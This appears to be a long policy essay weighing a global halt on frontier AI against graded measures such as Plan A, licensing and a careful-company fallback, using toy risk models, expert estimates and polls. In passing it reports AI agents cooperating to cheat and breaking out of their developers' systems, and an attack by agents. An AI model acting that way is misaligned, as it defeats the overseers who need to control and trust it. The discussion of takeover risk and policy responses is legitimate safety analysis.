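The remaining question was how badly current alignment research is going. The defender thought that years or decades of extra time would substantially raise the chance of success, and that only someone very confident that current approaches are doomed should give up Plan A. The supporter thought that people keep avoiding the hard parts of the problem, and so expected things to go badly by default.

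Nate Soares of MIRI holds something close to that very strong belief. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as calling the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But Soares thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, because the honest answer is likely to be "back off" and few would listen. He could imagine an unusually competent and lucky humanity heeding the warnings and switching to a shutdown in time.

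After Plan A's release, another critic argued that a shutdown is easier to run because its only rule is to train nothing new until there is a very strong consensus that it's safe. Under Plan A, officials must keep deciding which safety cases are good enough, across many companies and several years, while everyone expects progress to continue. One Plan A co-author agreed that the first phase of a stop is simpler and harder to get wrong, but still preferred Plan A because of the danger that the deal would fall apart.

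### What numbers exist

In 2025, Greenblatt made one of the first attempts to estimate how the risk of an AI takeover depends on political will to deal with misalignment. He put the risk at 75% with almost no such will, and far lower if governments reached a strong international agreement to slow down. These estimates are one careful forecaster's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

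Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, turned similar judgements into a mathematical model. A laboratory starts with AI that can automate the engineering side of machine learning, and at full speed it takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses top experts. It spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. The chance of a catastrophe in that period is

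P = 1 − exp(−H)

where H is the hazard added up over all the months. Part of the hazard comes from time spent with a dangerous model in use, and part comes from each step up to a stronger one. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later hazard by the same proportion, so research done early protects against more of it.

Gan then lets a regulator shift compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the regulator moves most of that compute early, a 75% risk of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% risk falls to 14%. In both cases H drops by nearly half, and no capability arrives later.

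This is the clearest example of the critics' case, since customers lose a little service and the danger falls a lot. But few people would accept a 51% chance of losing control of AI. The result also depends on Gan's hopeful assumption that safety work is productive enough for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Those figures come from the AI Futures Project's worked example of a licensing system. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, presents such numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk.

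Gan's model can't be used to judge whether a halt would do better, because it caps the delay to any capability at 12 months. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which introduced the underlying model, that limit is the estimated time a rival would need to catch up. A worldwide treaty would remove the reason for the limit by binding the rival too. If safety knowledge kept growing at the rate Gan assumes, a five-year pause at the start would reduce the 75% to a few per cent. If research were much less productive, even five years would achieve little. So without the limit, the result depends on the disputed question of how fast safety research moves.

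Three quarters of the hazard in Gan's baseline falls in the second half of capability development. At full speed, the hazard by the end is so high that a month at that level would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe. Anyone who believes this should want development to be very slow by then, or to have stopped earlier. The model also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months, which pessimists would reject.

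The next table compares three measures, each starting from a risk of 75%. The last column shows each reduction as a share of 75 percentage points, the largest reduction possible.

| Measure | Risk that remains | Reduction | Share of the largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety compute, paid for by customers | 51% | 24 points | 32% |
| American licensing with risk limits | 40% | 35 points | 47% |
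| Plan A | about 15% | 60 points | 80% |

These figures come from separate exercises, and Kokotajlo did not derive his 15% from a model. Still, they show that the critics' claim depends on which measure is used and how much risk a halt would leave. If Plan A works as well as he thinks, a halt could lower the risk by at most another 15 percentage points. Domestic measures achieve less than half the risk reduction of a perfect halt. But if a halt would itself leave a 20% risk, American licensing would provide 35 of the 55 points of reduction available, or 64%.

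### What people would give up under a halt

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), published a paper in 2026 on when to build superintelligence. He considers only people alive today. About 60 million of them die each year, and a safe superintelligence might be able to extend their lives greatly. As Carlsmith summarises the argument, waiting is worthwhile only while each further year reduces the risk of death from superintelligence by more than the risk of dying from ordinary causes in that year. Bostrom concludes that once people have the most advanced systems they can make safe, they should generally accept a delay of at most a few years. That can hold even if the initial risk is 99%, because the argument depends on how fast the risk falls.

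Carlsmith thinks ignoring future generations would be a glaring moral omission. He also thinks Bostrom overstates the yearly chance of death. Bostrom uses 2.5%, assuming people have forty years left on average, but dividing 60 million annual deaths by eight billion people gives 0.75%. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

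That is a low bar. Even at the slowest rate of alignment research considered earlier, λ = 0.01 a year, a halt would meet the 0.1% threshold easily and the 0.75% threshold narrowly, provided that an unaligned superintelligence is nearly certain to be fatal. It would not meet Bostrom's 2.5% threshold. Carlsmith expects a delay of at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, to be worth it.

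The economic loss is harder to estimate. A halt like the one MIRI has drafted would leave most existing models in use, and Kokotajlo expects that even if AI were frozen at today's abilities, it would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. The loss would be whatever stronger models could have added beyond that, which is enormous if Plan A's growth figures are anywhere near right.

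A halt that breaks down will also be followed by a faster race than the one it interrupted if companies keep buying chips while training is on hold. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another of Gan's companion papers, a laboratory that pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. Kokotajlo thinks a failed deal could leave the world with ten or even a hundred times as much compute.

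A critic quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* calls this hardware dry tinder. The critic argues that if the original risk of extinction was only 10%, because compute shortages would have kept progress gradual, a stockpile could cause an explosion in capability that would not otherwise have happened. The post replies that speed may not be the main source of risk, and that the risk will also depend on what people have learned about alignment by then.

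This objection weakens Plan A more than MIRI's draft. Plan A keeps adding data centres and relies on governments to destroy them if the deal fails, which is when each government would most want to keep its own. MIRI's draft lets governments limit chip production. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant suggested a middle course that would heavily restrict the supply of chips but do little to stop algorithms from improving. The participant thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

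Enforcing a halt would be intrusive, and Carlsmith thinks it would become much more so the longer the halt lasted. At the rate of algorithmic progress he cites, which is close to the one assumed in MIRI's draft, a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute would match a frozen frontier in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. But governments that wanted to be sure nobody was working on algorithms in secret would need a surveillance system that he finds frightening in itself. He worries most that such a system would concentrate power, and also that authoritarian rivals could use the halt to catch up with democracies.

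The last drawback is that safety research itself would suffer. In 2023 Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued that alignment researchers need feedback from real models, and that a pause would limit them to the models they already had. Researchers had spent years on theory before large language models arrived, and she thought that work had achieved little.

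Her point was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers who stopped at GPT-4 would never have seen agents that cooperate to cheat or break out of their developers' systems. Today they have plenty of serious misbehaviour to study, and they are far from explaining how even small models work. A halt would still prevent them from learning what appears only in stronger models and from using those models' help. Pessimists accept these losses because they expect the help to be unreliable where people most need it.

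### If the halt collapses first

These costs would buy nothing if the halt ended before researchers had an answer. The earlier model of alignment research can include this possibility. Suppose again that researchers solve alignment at a constant yearly rate λ, and that the halt collapses at a constant yearly rate μ (mu). The chance that the solution comes first is

λ / (λ + μ)

With μ = 0.05, a halt lasts twenty years on average unless a solution ends it sooner. The table shows how the result changes with both rates, which are again invented for illustration.

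| Yearly rate of solving alignment | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.05 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| λ = 0.033 | 77% | 40% | 25% |
| λ = 0.3 | 97% | 86% | 75% |

The middle column is a problem for pessimists, because if alignment is as hard as they think, even a two-decade halt will probably fail. They need either an extraordinarily durable treaty or a way to speed up research without stronger AI, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares put so much hope in enhanced human researchers.

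It does not help their critics much either. At λ = 0.01, two extra years of slower progress would raise the chance of success from 2% to only 4%, while the halt would raise it to 17%. Someone can therefore believe that a halt would probably fail and still consider it by far the best option.

According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance that a deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, which implies a μ of about 0.065. One author gave a figure of 35% to 40% for the first five years, which implies 0.09 to 0.10. Both estimates count deals that survive in a weakened form as failures, so the rate of outright collapse would be lower.

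Carlsmith argues that a country may prefer not to race if its rival holds back, though people often assume it would race regardless. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is racing, you have good reason to race too. If your rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that. Restraint can then last without much enforcement, but only if the leaders on both sides believe the danger is real.

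The same model can be used to compare a halt with Plan A. Suppose stronger models make alignment research k times as fast, but also add a yearly chance c of a catastrophe while the deal is in force. If both deals would collapse at the same rate μ, Plan A has the better odds whenever

c < (k − 1) × μ

With μ = 0.05 and research five times as fast, Plan A is better unless supervised models have more than a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If they only double the speed of research, the limit is 5%. If they don't help with the hard part of the problem at all, k is 1 and any added danger makes Plan A worse. λ drops out of the comparison, so the difficulty of alignment affects this choice only through how much AI can help and how dangerous it is.

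The limit depends heavily on how durable the deal is. If μ were only 0.01, the limit for research at five times the speed would fall from 20% to 4% a year, because people with a stable halt can wait for safer ways to make progress. One of Plan A's authors made a similar point informally, writing that if a breakdown were very unlikely, the two plans would be close in value and a complete stop might be better.

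### Does a 10% risk settle the matter?

Pessimists often reply that people can recover from lost growth but not from extinction, so even a 10% risk is intolerable and the losses from a halt hardly matter. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously. He writes that anyone who admits survival might require restraint but refuses to consider it has in effect decided that in those cases "our plan is to die".

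The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't justify an unlimited delay. Suppose a halt would completely remove a 10% risk. If other existential threats pose a 0.1% yearly risk, eliminating the 10% risk would justify waiting about 105 years. If only people alive today count, and they die at 0.75% a year, it would justify 14 years, or about four with Bostrom's 2.5%. Someone who cares about future generations can accept a very long halt to remove a 10% risk, while someone concerned only with the living has reason to end the halt well before MIRI would.

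These figures compare a halt with doing nothing. If Plan A would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, a halt could lower it by at most two more percentage points, which are worth about 20 years on the first measure and less than three on the second. Pessimists who believed that milder measures would work this well would have little reason to insist on a halt of several decades. Most pessimists don't believe it, and their case for a halt depends far more on that disbelief than on the 10% figure.

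Carlsmith also criticises campaigners who demand near certainty before development resumes. During a halt, the world would still be exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, and those risks may be growing as AI spreads dangerous knowledge. He wants the decision to restart to depend on how much each further year of delay is achieving. Under that rule, the halt could be long if research were progressing steadily and short if it had stalled. MIRI, by contrast, would treat stalled research as a reason to keep waiting.

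He takes a position between the two camps. He thinks a coalition that controlled compute could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for alignment research, but he doubts that anyone could sustain a halt for decades. So he wants governments to be able to stop AI development, but he rejects the view that safety researchers should abandon technical work and campaign only for a ban.

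### Who should believe that graded measures are enough?

For a simple slowdown, the answer depends mostly on λ. The next table compares the slowdown from the earlier example, which delays superintelligence from two years away to four, with a halt whose risk of collapse is 5% a year.

| Yearly rate λ | Success with no slowdown | With the slowdown | With the halt | Share of the halt's gain that the slowdown provides |
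|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 4% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.033 | 6% | 12% | 40% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 70% | 86% | 61% |

A slowdown provides most of the benefit only in the last row. The table counts every collapse as a failure; if researchers had two more years after a collapse, that 61% would fall to 53%. It is therefore reasonable to say that slowing down is nearly as good as stopping, and requires much less sacrifice, if you expect a solution within a few years, but not if you expect it to take thirty.

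Someone can expect Plan A to provide most of the benefit even when alignment is hard for unaided humans, but only if they believe that supervised models can do a large part of the research, that people can tell good answers from bad ones, and that officials will stop when the evidence turns against them. Kokotajlo believes these things are probably achievable in a world that carries out Plan A very well. Soares doubts that people can judge the answers and that officials will stop. If he is right, making research five times as fast would mostly produce wrong answers sooner, and Plan A would help mainly by showing governments why they should stop.

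Some graded measures would also be much easier to put in place than others. Shifting compute to safety research is cheap and needs no treaty, but on Gan's numbers it leaves a 51% risk. Plan A would save most of the growth and medical progress that a halt gives up. But it would need a deal between the United States and China, inspections of nearly all large data centres, and a willingness to stop for years if alignment remained unsolved. A government able to arrange all that would have most of what it needs for a halt.

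## Does demanding a full halt help or hurt weaker measures?

No government has agreed to Plan A or to a halt, so campaigners still have to decide what to ask for, and that may differ from the policy they think is best. A campaigner who thinks only a halt is safe might ask for licences because legislators are more likely to pass them, while one who would be content with licences might demand a halt to leave room for bargaining.

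The earlier comparison between a halt and a two-year slowdown shows roughly when demanding a halt is worthwhile. Suppose the demand makes a halt slightly more likely but a slowdown less likely. If researchers solve alignment at a yearly rate of 0.01, adding one percentage point to the chance of a halt is worth losing about 7.6 points from the chance of a slowdown. At a rate of 0.033 it is worth losing 5.6 points, and at 0.3 only 1.6. Pessimists therefore have reason to demand a halt even if doing so lowers the chance of a slowdown several times as much as it raises the chance of a halt. If it lowers that chance ten times as much, even a pessimist should ask for less, but nobody has measured the actual ratio.

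### The case for asking for everything

In a 2023 essay, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe argued that safety advocates were hiding what they believed. Leahy and Gabe had discussed a moratorium with researchers, investors and politicians, and said that too many of them thought a stop would be good but infeasible. These people would therefore ask for something feasible and keep quiet about the stop, because sounding extreme would damage their credibility. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, since it predictably leads others to believe something false.

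Leahy and Gabe also thought it was bad strategy for researchers to praise responsible scaling policies more loudly than they admitted to wanting a stop, because outsiders concluded that experts saw an acceptable way to carry on. People repeatedly told Leahy and Gabe that theirs was a minority view. They complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. ARC, the research organisation where METR began, had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. If Leahy and Gabe are right, a modest policy can make a halt harder to get because it gives companies a respectable way to keep scaling.

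The extreme expense of a halt gives pessimists another reason to be blunt. A president who hears that AI needs better testing will pay for that. But presidents have little reason to give up years of economic growth and negotiate with China over every large data centre unless they believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

Leahy and Gabe wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to say publicly that a sane world would stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. Safety staff and then company leaders would repeat the message until they could all coordinate openly against anyone who kept racing.

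MIRI launched a public campaign in November with the agency Don't Panic, including a video for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York, according to *rcc's Shortform* (2026). rcc is glad that MIRI is spending money on this but doubts that the video will persuade newcomers, because it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten anyone, and may convince them only that human extinction would be bad.

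### Is it dishonest to ask for less?

The most popular reply to Leahy and Gabe's essay compared AI policy to the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, and this is honest as long as they don't conceal that they would prefer $20. Similarly, someone could think that a perfect society would stop AI but that scaling policies are the best thing to push for in ours.

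Another commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the labs believed the statement that Leahy and Gabe wanted them to make. If they didn't, the essay would be accusing people of secret dishonesty when they honestly disagreed. Some of them, including Karnofsky, did say such things publicly that autumn.

But one commenter who did not share Leahy's pessimism thought Leahy had a point about company leaders. In May 2023, a senator reminded Sam Altman of his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman answered by talking about jobs. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The commenter thought that anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% should say so when an elected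 government asks.

This seems right, and it is the hardest part of the candour argument to reject. It requires people to be open about how dangerous they think AI is and which policy they would prefer, but it doesn't stop them from supporting a weaker bill. Lifland, for example, calls for an American pause and supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies in the same post. Yudkowsky similarly called a six-month moratorium better than none in 2023.

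A commenter who works in animal advocacy objected on more practical grounds, arguing that other social movements succeeded by compromising and working within the political system. The commenter thought an uncompromising demand was better suited to a cause that already had wide support. Someone replied that AI was different because campaigners were asking companies not to kill everyone. The commenter answered that high stakes don't change which strategy is most likely to work.

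Demanding a full halt can also drive away allies. Many safety researchers want governments to slow AI development but don't want the most careful companies to stop by themselves, and they may avoid a campaign that demands unilateral halts. Opponents of regulation can use the same campaign to portray every licensing bill as the first step towards a ban.

### Should a careful company stop alone?

In the autumn of 2026, the debate shifted to what happens if the demand for a full halt fails. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticised a position he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He describes its supporters as believing that a company worried about alignment must stop even if its rivals won't, and that its employees should quit even if they work on safety. They also believe, he says, that a country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever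 other countries do. He complained that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause that he hopes would last decades, which he calls "Plan A". (His label also covers a complete stop, so it is broader than the AI Futures Project's.) But he also wants a fallback, "Plan C", in which the companies that care most about alignment would stay ahead until they were about to reach superintelligence, then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted. During the pause, they would use their very advanced models for alignment research, and they would release a superintelligence at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up.

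Alexander concedes that this plan is dangerous, but he can't think of a much better one for a world without a global pause. The plan works only if careful companies are ahead and have good alignment teams. If those companies stop and their safety researchers resign, less careful people will build superintelligence first. Alexander thinks some campaigners would give up this fallback for a tiny improvement in the odds of a global pause, or for no improvement at all.

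*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) supports Alexander on economic grounds. To be safe, companies have to pay for monitoring and accept delays, which Decker thinks they can afford only with a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker is far less worried than Alexander, since he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. Mechanize, the company Barnett and his co-authors founded, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.

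The fallback may not help much. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use. Under the constant-rate model used earlier, a month of ordinary research has about a 2.5% chance of solving alignment at the most hopeful rate and less than 0.1% at the least hopeful. Alexander is counting on advanced models to make that month far more productive. If they made research thirty times as fast, a month would equal two and a half years of ordinary research, and the chances would rise to about 53% and 2.5%. Like Plan A, Plan C therefore depends on help from models that pessimists would not trust.

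Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed with what he called Alexander's strongest point, that much of humanity's chance of survival may lie in worlds without a global pause. He also accepted that an extreme version of stopping alone would damage Plan C if fully carried out. But campaigners can influence only a few companies and people at a time, and he expected reasonable versions to help even Plan C on balance. He reasoned that a company that advances capabilities uses up time everyone needs, and that people who resign from major laboratories and explain why raise public awareness.

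Mowshowitz also rejected the idea that every person has to support both plans. He thought the world as a whole should prepare a fallback, but that one person can campaign for a pause while another works on alignment inside a company. He denied that safety advocates had agreed to focus exclusively on a pause, and thought he and Alexander disagreed less in practice than it might appear.

To reduce the risk of extinction, a unilateral stop must be likely enough to persuade other companies to stop too. How likely depends on how much safer the careful company is than its rivals. The table shows the risk of extinction in three cases. The first applies Carlsmith's earlier example of two rival countries to companies, and the other two use invented numbers. All three assume that the race will continue unless one company stops first.

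| Case | Risk if the careful company keeps racing | Risk if it stops and nobody follows | Risk if everyone stops | Chance of others following that makes stopping worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's numbers | 50% | 60% | 10% | More than 20% |
| The company resumes after a short pause | 50% | 52% | 10% | More than about 5% |
| A pessimist's numbers | 95% | 96% | 10% | More than about 1% |

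Pessimists need only a slight chance that others will follow, because they think even the careful company would probably destroy the world. Alexander thinks it matters a good deal who wins, so he needs a much better chance.

The middle row resembles Geoffrey Irving's proposal for a company to pause alone and resume if no rival follows. Irving says that Alexander was attacking a strawman and that Alexander admitted this deep in his own post. Under Irving's proposal, the company could define the pause around its existing teams, which would disrupt it much less than a definition negotiated with competitors. It could then work with other companies and governments to make the definition stricter.

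Irving also disputes the assumption that a company would be more willing to promise a pause if its rivals pause too than to pause unconditionally. To keep a conditional promise, executives would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped and what those rivals would do next. Irving thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. His own plan has a similar difficulty later, because the company that paused has to judge whether enough rivals have followed before it decides to resume, and it will have a commercial reason to conclude that they haven't.

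### Can the careful side race to win?

On 28 November, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with an American technology entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to win the AI race. He finds Alexander's version far more thoughtful but says the two are the same in practice, because in both the good side races to build dangerous AI first so that it can do the necessary work before the bad side catches up.

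Buterin bases this on an older essay by Alexander about "symmetric" and "asymmetric" weapons. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, while honest debate is asymmetric because people who are right can usually produce better evidence. Racing to superintelligence looks symmetric, since any company can believe it is the careful one and getting there first doesn't prove it right. Buterin thinks Alexander's circle in the San Francisco Bay Area has shifted from seeking agreement among large coalitions to backing a small one. He claims only medium confidence in his argument.

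*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he doesn't think the better side should surrender if attempts at a bargain fail. Similarly, he opposes war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed.

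Pace answers with his own analogies. In one, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens builds an army to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, it should presumably arrest the citizens too. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to kill everyone if it wins, whereas a careful company's superintelligence might. Alexander's analogies fit if the careful company would probably build something safe, and Pace's fit if it probably wouldn't, so the argument about tactics depends on how hard alignment is.

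Some people change their minds when they slowly discuss whether money and effort should go to alignment research or to slowing AI. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it exchanged private drafts on this question. They revised their statements in response to each other until both were ready to publish, and by then they had come to agree on many points.

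### What do the public want?

Polls show strong American support for slowing AI and less for stopping it. In an AP-NORC survey of American adults, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", including majorities in every party and age group, while 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow" (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

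A question about speed doesn't show which policy people want or what they would give up for it. Their reasons also vary. josefely lists job losses, inequality and data centres' electricity use among the reasons someone might want a slowdown, none of which requires believing that AI could cause human extinction.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening them. Someone worried mainly about misuse might be satisfied with licences and better security.

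The polls closest to the choice between a halt and a slowdown seem to conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Both can be true if people like the AI they already use but don't want a far more powerful kind. In that case, "ban superintelligence" is a more popular demand than "stop AI development", even though a strict ban could stop most frontier work.

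Support for a ban may also be conditional. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI given good evidence of safety. MIRI could reasonably count both groups as supporters, but so could someone who favours strict licensing.

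### Have radical demands moved any laws?

The evidence from 2026 is thin. The most dramatic change came on 12 September, when, within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Campaigners had by then spent more than three years demanding a halt, which may have made a slowdown sound moderate. But Amodei's stated reasons were the speed-up in AI research and the attack by OpenAI's agents, and the companies might have done the same even if nobody had demanded a halt.

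Supporters of a ban have at least persuaded legislators to propose one, in the bills from Sanders in America and Sobel in Britain. Neither bill has become law, and nobody has shown that either made licensing easier or harder to pass.

An earlier case in California is just as hard to interpret. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that required far less than a halt, and a year later he signed the weaker SB 53. The first bill may have made the second easier to pass, or its sponsors may have lost a year by asking for too much.

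There has also been a backlash against campaigners, including those who ask for less than a halt. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) accuses effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, of a premeditated effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Asking for less may therefore not protect campaigners from such attacks. Grace thinks safety advocates worry too much about involving the public, and that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much.

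A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay suggested that they might produce a "radical flank effect", in which an extreme group makes moderates look more reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines found something like this in the American civil rights movement, where outside donations to moderate groups rose as more radical ones became prominent. In two online experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg also found that a radical faction increased support for a moderate one. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from radical goals. MIRI and ControlAI pursue a radical goal through books, advertisements and draft laws, so these experiments give little reason to expect their demand to help moderates.
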